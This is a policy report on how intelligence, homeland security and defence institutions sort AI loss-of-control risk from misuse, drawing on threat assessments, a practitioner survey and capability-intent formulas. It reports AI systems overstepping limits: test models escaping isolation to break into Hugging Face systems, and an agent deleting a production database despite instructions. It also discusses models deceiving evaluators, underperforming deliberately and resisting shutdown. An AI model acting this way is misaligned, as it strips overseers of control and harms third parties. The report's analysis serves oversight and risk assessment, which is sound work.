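# How National Security Institutions Sort AI Loss-of-Control Risk from Misuse Risk

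## Misuse, loss of control and the institutions that assess threats

Governments have several kinds of institution that watch for dangers to the state and its population, and in the past few years most of them have had to form a view of artificial intelligence (AI). Much of their attention goes to two dangers, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm that people do by using an AI system for a hostile or criminal purpose. Loss of control is a state in which an AI system acts outside its authorised limits and its operators can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what it does. The common view is that security institutions give misuse a much higher priority than loss of control. Whether this is accurate depends partly on how the terms are defined, because the two dangers overlap and because intelligence officers, emergency planners and AI researchers mean different things by "threat" and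 even by "control".

### An example of each

Misuse is easier to recognise than loss of control. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected an espionage operation in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's model Claude. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the case, which had the perpetrator, sponsor and purpose that investigators hope to find.

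More such cases have followed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including surveillance, fraud, biological misuse and conventional weapons cases. Those responsible included suspected state groups, spyware vendors and ordinary criminals. CyberScoop highlighted a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. Anthropic chose cases that were notable or new, so they illustrate the range of misuse well but are poor evidence of how common it is.

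Reuters reported in *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* that in most of these operations the AI did or coordinated much of the work, while humans often oversaw it. The distinction between misuse and loss of control therefore depends on whether the people running the system can still stop it, not on how autonomous the system is.

The closest real event to loss of control came in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test got around the controls that should have isolated them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a coordinated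 hack lasting several days. The case only partly meets the definition of loss of control. The models acted outside their limits and nobody stopped them for days, but once a security alert led OpenAI's staff to the activity, they began halting the test runs and locked away the main model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper from the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, still called loss of control a "hypothetical state" in February 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research with advisers from more than 30 countries and organisations, applies the term only when a system is outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It names three ingredients: the capability to undermine control,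 a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives the system the access to do damage. It also judged that AI agents could not yet operate on their own for as long as such scenarios require. The July break-in has weakened that judgement, though it did not really test whether a system could keep running while people tried to shut it down.

### Misalignment is a cause

Discussions of loss of control often shift to misalignment, a gap between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers or users intended. Misalignment is one possible cause of loss of control, but either can occur without the other.

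Bengio and colleagues describe a harmless case in which an agent learned the wrong goal, which can cause loss of control, but nobody lost control of it. Researchers trained the agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, says that loss of control can also result from "pure malfunctions", faults that have nothing to do with the system's goals. It argues that such faults would still occur occasionally even if researchers solved alignment, because nobody can guarantee their absence in advance. Misalignment is therefore only one risk factor, and an official who hears that a laboratory has found it in a model still needs to know what the system can access and who can switch it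 off.

### Cases that fall between the two

If a foreign intelligence service steals the weights of an advanced model, the developer can no longer monitor, correct or shut down the copy, and in everyday speech has lost control of it. But the thieves now operate the model, and any harm it causes while doing what they want is misuse. The theft becomes loss of control only if the model also escapes the thieves' control. The nearest case on the public record falls well short of such a theft. Reuters reported that Anthropic accused Chinese AI firms of trying to extract and replicate Claude's capabilities, which is a way of imitating a model without taking its weights.

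When a user deliberately releases an autonomous agent with instructions to copy itself and resist shutdown, the release is misuse and the result may be loss of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote a 2025 strategy paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that lists such a user among the ways control could fail. The user need not be malicious. Bengio and colleagues mention people who believe humans should have less control over AI, and people who grow attached to a system and want to free it of restrictions, though they stress that nobody knows how common such motives are. Police or intelligence officers might catch the user before the release, but an arrest afterwards would not end the harm.

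In the third case, which has no culprit, companies, armed forces and ministries could hand over decisions to machines bit by bit until nobody can take them back. Researchers call this passive loss of control, as opposed to the active kind, in which a system undermines its overseers. Bengio and colleagues cite some early evidence of the dependence that would drive it, a clinical study in which doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after several months of working with AI. The step from that to a society unable to govern itself is mostly conjecture. A gradual handover is also hard to put on a list of risks because it has no obvious start date. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their classification because they consider it too uncertain for their method.

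### Three degrees of loss of control

That classification is useful because people apply "loss of control" to events of very different sizes. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes it as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* limited the term to cases with "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues apply both to a real incident in which a coding system wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The European wording, read literally, covers the incident, but the report's does not, because the humans regained control easily.

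Older uses of "loss of control" add to the confusion. In US defence documents, the phrase can refer to an adversary seizing an autonomous or nuclear weapon, so a defence official may reasonably think of an enemy when hearing it. In aviation, it can refer to an aircraft leaving its intended flight path.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They plotted these 12 by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), and distinguished three degrees of loss of control.

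- **Deviation** causes limited harm and is easy to contain. The deleted database belongs here, as does an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. The upper limit is the economic loss at which the US government has treated an event as one of national significance.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and the system resists removal while people take the machines offline.
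- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and total, as in human extinction. The remaining four scenarios are of this degree.

Stix and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for the bounded and strict degrees. They see deviations as possible early signs of something worse.

The scale is more useful as vocabulary than as measurement. Its data points are stories that researchers wrote, with estimated costs between $30 billion and $550 trillion. It uses the same dollar figure as a proxy for both severity and persistence, so its two axes are not independent, and it has no proper place for a low-cost incident that nobody can stop. Still, officials can avoid much misunderstanding by asking which degree a colleague means. People who dismiss "loss of control" as science fiction usually mean the strict degree, while those who insist that it happens every week usually mean deviation.

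### Threats and hazards

In intelligence usage, a threat is a possible harm that analysts attribute to an actor with the capability and intent to cause it. A hazard is a source of harm that needs no hostile intent, such as an earthquake, an epidemic or an industrial accident. Misuse fits the definition of a threat. Loss of control looks more like a hazard, but an unusual one, because the capabilities that Bengio and colleagues associate with it include deceiving people and evading oversight, whereas an earthquake does not respond to the people preparing for it. They define these capabilities only by a system's observable behavior, without assuming consciousness. A system with no hostile intent in the human sense could therefore still frustrate countermeasures much as an adversary would.

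Official usage is looser than these definitions. In 2011, the US Department of Homeland Security led a Strategic National Risk Assessment to identify the incidents that posed the greatest "threat" to the country, and it included natural and technological hazards as well as adversarial ones. A danger can also count as a security matter without coming from an enemy. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer for national security practitioners from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, includes financial meltdowns from AI trading and accidental weapons exchanges alongside AI-assisted biological weapons.

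### Who assesses what

Four kinds of institution deal with these dangers, and it helps to look at what each one produces.

Intelligence agencies assess what actors such as foreign governments, terrorist groups and criminal networks can do, what they want, and what they will probably do next. The best-known public example is the Annual Threat Assessment, an unclassified report by the US intelligence community. It draws on information about people and organisations, much of it secret.

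Homeland security and civil-contingency bodies produce national risk assessments and plan for the consequences of an event whatever its cause, because a hospital without electricity needs a generator whether a storm or a saboteur cut the line. For that reason, the 2011 US assessment covered floods and wildfires alongside cyberattacks. Of the four kinds of institution, these bodies have the most practice with harms that nobody intended.

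Defence ministries write requirements for what equipment must be able to do and doctrine for how forces should use it. They deal with loss of control mainly as a problem with their own systems. For instance, a ministry might require that an operator be able to recall an autonomous drone after its radio link fails. This is serious work on control, but it concerns machines the ministry buys, which is a different problem from a model escaping a private company's test environment.

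The technical institutes that test models include public bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute (the AI Safety Institute until 2025), and independent ones, such as METR. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR assessed whether the model posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control, and it summarised the work in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The evaluators used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming, which they thought unlikely, and had OpenAI answer a checklist about whether the measurements could be misleading. The UK institute gave two models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, tasks that a self-replicating system would have to perform. Bengio and colleagues report that the models did well at obtaining computing power and unevenly at the rest. Both models are now long out of date. This is a persistent weakness of such evidence,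 because a test describes one model under particular conditions and its successor may behave differently within months.

These products contain intelligence judgements, not policy decisions. An intelligence judgement states what analysts believe is happening or is likely to happen, and how good their evidence is. A policy decision commits the government to act, and should take account of matters on which analysts have no special authority, such as cost, law and public opinion. The two are easy to confuse. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that even a five percent probability of the worst case should compel decision-makers to treat loss of control as a security priority. Analysts can judge whether the probability is five percent, but ministers must decide whether that is high enough to justify the priority. A government can therefore accept a judgement that loss of control is unlikely and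 still spend heavily to prevent it, and a brief mention in an intelligence report does not prove that officials are indifferent.

### Five steps at which sorting happens

Institutions can treat misuse and loss of control differently at five steps as a technical finding moves up to a minister. First, analysts define what counts as a threat, and a rule that every threat needs a hostile actor may exclude a danger before anyone has assessed it. Second, they judge likelihood, which is easier for misuse because it has a growing record of incidents, while severe loss of control has none. Third, they rank the two risks against each other and against the government's other concerns, by likelihood and impact over a chosen period. Fourth, the government decides which agency takes on each risk, with the staff and budget that go with it. Fifth, someone decides in advance which warning signs to watch for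 and whom to tell when they appear.

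## What official assessments and security practitioners say about the two risks

Both published assessments and the views of the people who work in security institutions can be used to test the claim that these institutions put misuse first. The two may differ, because published assessments must pass clearance and fit a set format. For the United States, both are on record for 2026. The official texts contain less about AI misuse than that claim implies. The practitioners do rank misuse first, but they also give loss of control much higher odds than that ranking would suggest.

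### The US Annual Threat Assessments

The US intelligence community's 2024 Annual Threat Assessment discussed AI mostly in terms of how rivals were using it, such as for Chinese surveillance and Russian deepfakes. It also warned that AI and biotechnology were spreading faster than companies and governments could prevent dangerous outcomes, a concern that does not depend on an adversary. The 2025 edition discussed AI chiefly as part of the challenge from China. It said that Beijing wanted to displace the United States as the leading AI power by 2030, and that the Chinese military probably planned to use large language models to spread fake news and imitate people online.

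The 2026 edition has a short section on AI, 15 sentences long (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). Two sentences concern human control of machines. Four concern the progress of rival powers, including two about China by name. The rest explain what AI is, why American leadership and advanced chips matter, and how armed forces and intelligence services use the technology. No sentence describes a hostile state or a criminal group using AI to harm Americans. The closest is a remark that AI could influence "offensive and defensive cyber operations", which names no attacker.

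The 2026 assessment's section on cyber threats, where one would expect to find misuse of AI, covers China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware gangs at some length without mentioning AI. The passages on AI and cyber threats therefore do not support the idea that the assessment ranks misuse of AI above loss of control. The main concern about AI in those passages is that the United States could lose its lead.

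The premise fits the document as a whole better. The analysts list their top concerns for the American homeland as organised crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist terrorism, competition between major powers, and weapons of mass destruction. Almost all of these involve people who want something. The list includes neither AI misuse nor loss of AI control, but a reader who already worries about hackers or terrorists can easily imagine them using AI, whereas nothing on the list prepares a reader for a system that escapes its developers' control.

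The two sentences on control are also advice, unlike most of the assessment. The analysts write that "it is essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines", and they call for careful engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before military and intelligence applications come into wide use. Elsewhere they use estimative language, the standard words that stand for ranges of probability: Chinese, Russian and North Korean forces "almost certainly" will keep improving their missiles, and Iranian-backed hackers "probably" will be less technically advanced than the state's own. They use no such word for loss of control, so a minister or member of Congress cannot tell from the assessment how likely the analysts think it is.

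The Director of National Intelligence went further when presenting the assessment to the Senate in March 2026. The prepared statement from the Director's office (ODNI, 2026) says it is critical for humans to stay in control of how AI is used and of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". This describes a threat from the machine itself, with no foreign government behind it, and shows that US intelligence leaders have raised loss of control.

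But the Director offered much more on misuse, judging that innovation in AI "will likely accelerate" cyber threats and citing an example. In August 2025, hackers used an AI tool to extort data from targets that included governments, health services, emergency services and religious institutions. The statement runs to several pages but has only one sentence about autonomous machines, which gives no example or probability. The text then turns immediately to China's ambition to lead the world in AI.

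### Is the agencies' restraint sound?

In "Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?" (September 2026), the journalist Ken Klippenstein considered the agencies' restraint sound. There is a good case for that view, and saying little may be the honest course. Intelligence analysts lose credibility when they pass on speculation, and in March 2026 they had many documented cases of criminals and spies using AI but none of a system that its operators could not stop. An agency that published a probability for such an event would have had to rely largely on AI researchers, who disagree widely.

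A brief mention is still weak evidence that the agencies consider the danger small. The analysts write that they focus on the most direct and serious threats "primarily during the next year", so the document contains little information about a danger that might arrive in eight years. They also closed it to new information on 14 March 2026, months before the July break-ins, and they offer policymakers more in classified settings. The agencies' private views could be more or less alarming than the public text.

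The one-year focus is only a partial explanation, though, because in the same document the analysts project the number of missiles able to reach the United States out to 2035. They also spend three paragraphs on quantum computing, including the danger from a machine that could break current encryption, which they say no country has yet built. Evidently they can write about a distant, unprecedented harm when they can explain how it would happen and what it would damage. They do this for broken encryption, naming the financial, medical and government data at stake. They explain neither how loss of control would happen nor what it would damage, and that omission is harder to defend than the lack of a probability.

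### Exceptions in Britain, China and Europe

The clearest exception among security services is MI5, Britain's domestic security service. Its director general, Ken McCallum, gave a speech in October 2025 that was mainly about terrorism and hostile states but also raised potential future risks from "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight ...". He said that he was not forecasting film scenarios, and that AI might do harm without meaning to. The speech later prompted a debate in the House of Lords.

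McCallum's remark matters because he presented the problem as part of MI5's job. He also addressed intent, which usually separates a threat from a hazard, and did not treat its absence as a reason to ignore the danger. Still, he promised only that MI5 would think about the danger. He did not estimate how likely it was or suggest that it had overtaken terrorism or espionage as a priority.

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national standards committee released in September 2025, goes into more detail and makes preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. It raises the possibility that future systems could acquire resources for themselves, copy themselves and compete with humans for power. It also covers misuse, including help with biological and chemical weapons. The framework shows that an official Chinese body can write about loss of control plainly and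 at length, but it is not the Chinese counterpart of the Annual Threat Assessment, because a standards committee advises developers and regulators and does not publish the judgements of China's intelligence services.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives misuse and loss of control equal standing. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, which supervises the companies concerned. Developers of the most capable models who sign the code agree to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The first three are mostly forms of misuse. The code does not rank the four risks, and signatories must assess loss of control even if the others seem more pressing.

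The contrast comes partly from the documents' different purposes. The Commission needs to know what developers must test before releasing a model, and it can require a test for loss of control without identifying an adversary or deciding whether the event will happen this year. The US assessment tells Congress and the President which dangers deserve attention now. The US assessment's short passage and the Commission's full obligation could in principle rest on the same view of the risk.

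An Australian exercise offers similar evidence. *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), published on The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, describes research in which 64 experts assessed five national-scale AI threats using the British government's national risk assessment method. One was "unreliable agent actions", a threat that needs no hostile actor. The researchers concluded that general-purpose AI poses national security risks that existing measures do not adequately address. The research was done outside government and has no official authority, but the experts were able to use an official method to assess a danger without an adversary.

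### A survey of 111 practitioners

Official documents reveal little about what the people behind them believe. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of those people. The Institute for Security and Technology, which also published the same lead author's paper on loss of control, sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Respondents could claim $150 for answering more than 70 questions, and 16 respondents answered in an interview.

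About 87% of the survey's respondents had served in the US government or still did, with a median of ten years' service, and they include retired generals and former under secretaries. Among those with government experience, 47% had served in the defence department and only 21%, or about 20 people, in the intelligence community. The survey is therefore better evidence about the wider national security profession than about those who write threat assessments.

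The survey also does not represent that profession as a whole. The researchers used a convenience sample, recruiting people through professional networks and then asking them to suggest others. They acknowledge that this probably favours people who already consider AI an important policy issue, and 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the project, has its own position in the debate. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. These concerns do not make the answers false, but the percentages are precise only for the 111 respondents.

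Answers to one survey question support the common view that the security community worries more about misuse than about loss of control. Asked for the three greatest threats from AI to US national security, 72% of respondents included adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation, which is usually another form of misuse, came next at 51%. Security vulnerabilities in AI systems and humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems were each named by 39%.

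The answers about probability look quite different.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How likely is it that AI will operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%. The middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75%, and 87% of respondents said 10% or more |
| How likely is an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 40% of respondents said 5% or more, and 26% said 10% or more |
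| How likely is human extinction because of AI within 50 years? | A majority said less than 1% |
| How high a risk of catastrophe should society accept for the benefits of AI leadership? | 35% said less than 1%. 26% said 5% or more, including 12% who would accept 20% or more. 24% were too uncertain to answer |
| Will reliable warning signs precede AI with human-level abilities in all domains? | 39% were confident, 39% were sceptical and 5% were very confident |

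Respondents put the chance of AI operating outside human control within a decade at 33% overall, which is startling given that most of them ranked another concern first. But their answers clustered towards both ends of the scale, so 33% is a midpoint between groups that disagree, not a shared estimate. A quarter of respondents put the probability at 75% or higher, and another quarter at 15% or lower.

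The Institute for Security and Technology's own publicity has misstated its survey's results. Its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), reports that 33% of respondents expected the scenario within ten years. But 33% was the median probability respondents gave, and a person who gives an event a one-in-three chance does not expect it to happen. The data also do not support the lead author's statement at the launch, quoted by Mauro (2026) in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within ten years.

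The most quoted result is the press release's figure that 61% of respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate. That percentage covers only the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions, so it represents about 34 people, or roughly three in ten of the full sample. Of the 56, 45% placed the risk in a higher range than their limit. Another 16% placed the two in the same range, so someone in this group could believe that the risk is slightly below their limit. The survey does not establish that most security professionals believe their country is running an unacceptable risk, but it is still remarkable that a sizeable number do.

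The question covered any catastrophe caused by AI, so the result is not specific to loss of control, either. A respondent could well have been thinking of a terrorist group that used AI to design a pathogen. At the launch, the lead author described the result as being about humans losing control of AI, which is narrower than what the researchers asked.

### Why misuse ranks first when loss of control seems likely

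Several explanations could account for these results. The most obvious is that security professionals believe loss of control is quite likely but give it too low a priority, which may be true of some of them. The survey allows at least a rough test of most of the others.

Wording accounts for part of the gap. "Adversarial misuse" is a broad category that includes biological weapons, cyberattacks and anything else an enemy might do with AI. "Humans gradually ceding agency" covers only the passive kind of loss of control. A respondent who feared that a model would break out of a laboratory and resist shutdown had no obvious reason to choose it, so the 39% does not measure concern about loss of control as a whole.

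Each respondent chose three threats, so they could choose both misuse and ceded agency. Since 72% chose misuse and 39% chose ceded agency, at least 11% must have chosen both. Every respondent also saw the options in the same order, which can favour those near the top. Such order effects are usually modest, so they probably can't explain a gap of 33 percentage points alone.

The wording of the probability question matters just as much. The survey report describes it as the chance that AI "operates outside human control" within ten years, while the press release adds "with no way to regain it". An agent that ignored instructions for an afternoon might meet the first description. The second is close to the strict degree of loss of control, and a median of 33% for that would be extraordinary. It is hard to believe that most respondents had the strict version in mind, since a majority put the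 chance of extinction below 1%.

Severity is the most convincing explanation. Some 87% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to AI operating outside human control within ten years. Only 26% gave that high a chance to a catastrophe with more than 10 million deaths, even though the period for that question was longer, running until 2050. Around six in ten must therefore have put loss of control at 10% or more and the catastrophe below 10%. If people expect most losses of control to be limited or reversible, they can reasonably worry more about an engineered pandemic, even one they consider less likely.

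Other surveys show how strongly estimates depend on the size of the harm in question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding forecasting records) estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among the experts and 70% among the superforecasters. The practitioners' catastrophe question used a death threshold 200,000 times higher and had no alternative threshold for economic damage, so the practitioners' lower estimates do not show that they are less worried about AI.

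*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 AI experts, used a threshold between the two. It defined catastrophic harm as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming business as usual, the experts gave at least a 10% probability of such harm within five years for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. They also named national security among the sectors most vulnerable to most of these risks. The experts' estimates are much more pessimistic than the practitioners' answers about 10 million deaths, but the lower threshold and the economic alternative could account for most of the difference.

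**Time horizon** probably plays a part too. The practitioners gave a probability for loss of control over ten years, while the published ranking question covers threats from AI without naming a period. Many respondents consider misuse a present danger. Of the 25 who answered the section on chemical and biological weapons, 33% thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of bioweapons, and another 37% expected it to do so within two or three years. The median respondent did not expect AI with human-level abilities in all domains until 2032. Someone who ranks present dangers above future ones could consistently give all these answers. This explanation is plausible but remains a guess, since the researchers did not ask when within the ten years control might fail.

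**Tractability**, the idea that officials rank risks higher when they think they can do something about them, has less support. Of the respondents, 74% rated testing and evaluation of models as effective or highly effective against catastrophic AI risks, and 69% said the same of technical safeguards. One would expect less faith in these remedies if respondents thought loss of control was hopeless. They also supported firm limits on what machines may decide. Some 96% wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 70% wanted to stop AI from starting military actions that could escalate a conflict between states. Only 10% would prioritize developing systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous.

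Some evidence points the other way. None of the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity section was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. Of these respondents, 28% were somewhat confident, 48% thought it depended entirely on how the system was built, and 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible. In the open comments, several complained that no framework exists for acting on a warning sign even if someone notices one. An official could believe that the remedies work in principle and still doubt that the government would use them in time.

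The sample cannot explain the gap by itself, because the same group answered both questions. But respondents were recruited through the networks of an institute that studies AI risk, so the share who worry about loss of control is probably larger than in the profession as a whole. The median of 33% may therefore be too high for security professionals in general. Misuse's lead is probably real, because it appeared even in a group one would expect to put loss of control first.

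The totals may also overstate the contradiction. The respondents who gave loss of control a probability of 75% or more may be largely the same people who put ceded agency among their top three threats, while those who said 15% or less may have chosen misuse and disinformation. In that case, the profession would be divided, but few individuals would hold inconsistent views. The published results do not show how each respondent answered both questions. The institute has invited other researchers to analyse the data, and this comparison would be a good place to start.

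### The ranking changes with the question

Misuse ranked first elsewhere in the survey, but when the researchers asked about the risks of bringing AI into the armed forces, the top concern was that AI would speed up decisions beyond human commanders' ability to keep control. Of the respondents, 62% placed this in their top three. Fully autonomous weapons that kill without human authorisation came second, and the possibility that an adversary's AI would erode American technological superiority came third.

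The section on nuclear weapons produced a similar result. The 42 people who answered it were most worried about mistaken or ambiguous recommendations from AI systems and about officers trusting those recommendations too much under time pressure. Each was a top-three concern for 62% of them. In their comments, they feared an accidental war started by a false warning more than a deliberate attack. The cybersecurity group most often named a cascading failure across the whole network as the greatest risk from AI systems that connect to one another.

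These answers concern the military's own equipment, and most of the failures they describe would fall short of loss of control as defined here. A commander who follows a bad recommendation can, at least in theory, ignore the next one. Still, the answers suggest that security professionals can take a danger seriously even when no enemy is behind it. They think first of adversaries when asked about threats to the nation, but many of the same people think first of error and lost control when asked about machines their own side will operate.

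This suggests that the ranking depends heavily on which question an institution asks its staff. The Annual Threat Assessment covers threats to the United States, mostly over one year, and the practitioners ranked misuse highest on the most similar survey question. An institution that asked how its country's own AI systems might fail would probably get a different list from the same people. The survey closed on 15 July 2026, just before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so the practitioners answered without that example to consider.

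## How the definition of a threat favours risks with a human adversary

The first of the five steps is to decide whether a danger counts as a threat, which in intelligence work usually depends on an actor's capability and intent. Terrorist groups and foreign armies can meet this definition, but an AI system that pursues the wrong goal usually can't, however capable it is, because analysts don't know what to count as its intent. Some of the priority given to misuse may therefore come from the definition, before anyone has weighed the evidence.

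### Capability and intent

The best-known version of the test comes from the American political scientist J. David Singer, who published it in a 1958 article on the arms race, "Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma":

*perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent*

Singer was explaining how rival states come to fear each other, so his formula describes the danger a government perceives, which may differ from the real danger. Intelligence and police analysts have since used the same two terms as a working method.

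The formula multiplies capability by intent, so if either is zero, the product is zero. Britain's nuclear submarines could destroy American cities, but officials in Washington see no British intent to do so and therefore perceive no threat. A group that wants to commit mass murder but has no money, skills or weapons also scores close to zero.

Capability is usually easier to assess than intent. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and analysts can count troops or study captured equipment. To judge intent, analysts rely on intercepted messages, informants, public statements and past behaviour, and they often have to guess. Capability and intent also affect each other. *Mathematical modeling of the effects of "capability" and "intent"*, a later study of rivalry between states, combines them in one model for this reason. Earlier models had mostly followed either the growth of armaments or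 the relationship between the countries.

Some analysts add a third term, opportunity, especially in cybersecurity. A skilled and motivated hacker poses little threat to a computer that is not connected to any network. Adding opportunity makes the test stricter, since a danger has to score above zero on three terms rather than two.

### The homeland security formula

US homeland security officials use a different formula, which grew out of the effort to divide counter-terrorism money among cities and states after the attacks of September 2001:

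*risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence*

For terrorism, threat is the probability that someone attempts an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does. Suppose analysts put the chance of an attempt at 2% a year, the chance of success at 50% and the likely toll at 10,000 deaths. The risk is then 0.02 × 0.5 × 10,000, or 100 expected deaths a year.

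In this formula, intelligence agencies estimate the threat, engineers and inspectors examine the vulnerability of a port or power station, and doctors, economists and emergency planners model the consequences. For terrorist attacks, the agencies commonly base their threat estimate on capability and intent, which are Singer's two terms.

The Department of Homeland Security's *Risk Lexicon*, a glossary from 2010, also lets analysts use "threat" for natural hazards and accidents, where it means the likelihood that the event occurs. Homeland security officials can therefore assess a flood with the same formula as a bombing, but Singer's formula has no second meaning of "threat" that would allow this.

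### Two cases

A case of misuse and a case of possible loss of control illustrate the effect. In the first, a group wants a dangerous pathogen and uses an AI model to help obtain it. In the second, a capable AI system pursues a goal that its developers didn't intend, and no human wants it to do harm.

| Term | A group seeking a pathogen with AI help | An AI system pursuing an unintended goal |
|---|---|---|
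| Capability | The members' training, money and equipment, plus whatever the model adds | Results of tests on the model |
| Intent | Messages, statements, recruitment, earlier attacks | Nothing that intelligence analysts normally collect |
| Opportunity | Access to materials and victims | The networks, accounts and tools that the operators have connected to the system |
| Vulnerability | Weaknesses in disease surveillance and hospitals | Weak security and monitoring, and slow shutdown procedures |
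| Consequence | Epidemiological models | Scenarios, which vary greatly with the goal and the access |

Analysts can fill in most of the table for both cases, though the consequences of the second are much vaguer. The main difference is in the intent row.

Some invented numbers show how much that row matters. On a scale from 0 to 1, the group has a capability of 0.2 and an intent of 0.9, so its threat is 0.18. If the AI model doubles the group's capability to 0.4, the threat doubles to 0.36. The AI system has a capability of 0.45 and an intent of zero, so its threat is zero. A new version with twice the capability would still score zero, so evidence of growing capability, which testers are best at producing, can't change the assessment.

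An analyst who doesn't know the system's intent should leave the term blank, because entering a zero means judging that there is none. With a capability of 0.9 and an unknown intent, the threat could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9. That range is accurate but too wide to rank the system against anything else. An entry that nobody can score is easy to leave out of a short document, so a blank can exclude the case almost as effectively as a zero.

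A crisis game by RAND, a US research organisation, put its players in this position. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, which RAND ran four times with different participants, players advised the President during a massive cyberattack that the government was struggling to attribute. In the second turn, set about a week later, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents with no known motives, spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. Until then, an adviser could hope that identifying a country or group behind the attack would also reveal its intent, but identifying the AI agents left the intent unknown.

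### What the hazard column leaves out

The obvious solution is to treat the second case as a hazard, as the homeland security formula permits. If planners put the chance of a serious failure at 1% a year and keep the other figures from the earlier example, the expected toll is 50 deaths a year. The case is then back on the list, and planners can weigh it against floods and chemical spills when they allocate money.

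Unlike an attacker, an ordinary hazard doesn't respond to defences. Imagine two sites, each with a 50% chance of failing if something hits it. Engineers strengthen one until its chance of failure is only 10%. If a storm is equally likely to hit either site, the average chance of failure drops from 50% to 30%. An attacker who can tell the sites apart will choose the weaker one, so the chance stays at 50% and the engineers' work only affects which site is attacked. In 2010, the US National Research Council made a related criticism of the homeland security formula, that multiplying its terms works poorly when an attacker chooses targets by their vulnerability.

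An AI system that pursues a goal resembles an attacker in that it may try another route if one is closed, as OpenAI's models did in the July break-in. A planner who classifies such a system as a hazard, like a storm, assumes a passivity it may not have and will overestimate how much each new safeguard helps. Classifying it as a threat instead assumes a motive that may not exist.

### Treating goal-directed behaviour as intent

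Analysts could repair the formula by counting goal-directed behaviour as intent, without deciding whether a machine really wants anything. They would check whether, across different situations, a system keeps working towards a result and changes its methods when blocked.

*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, describes how people choose an AI agent's goal and constraints and the system works out the means. A passenger in a driverless taxi names a destination but doesn't specify each turn, and the car must sometimes react too fast to consult anyone. The system can therefore cause harm that nobody intended while pursuing a goal that a person gave it. An analyst who asks only about the operator's intent would find it harmless and miss this risk.

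Propensity, a concept already used in the AI safety literature, is a suitable replacement for the missing term, intent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists capability, propensity and access as the three ingredients of loss of control, and these correspond closely to capability, intent and opportunity. Propensity is a tendency that testers can observe in behaviour, so analysts could estimate it without a theory of machine minds.

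An AI system's harmful tendencies are hard to estimate well. A tendency seen in one test may not appear in another setting, and a system that can deceive its testers may conceal the tendency they are looking for. Intelligence agencies already try to estimate the intentions of spies, who also conceal them, but the agencies mostly lack the technical staff and access to models needed to estimate an AI system's tendencies.

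### Treating an AI system as an insider

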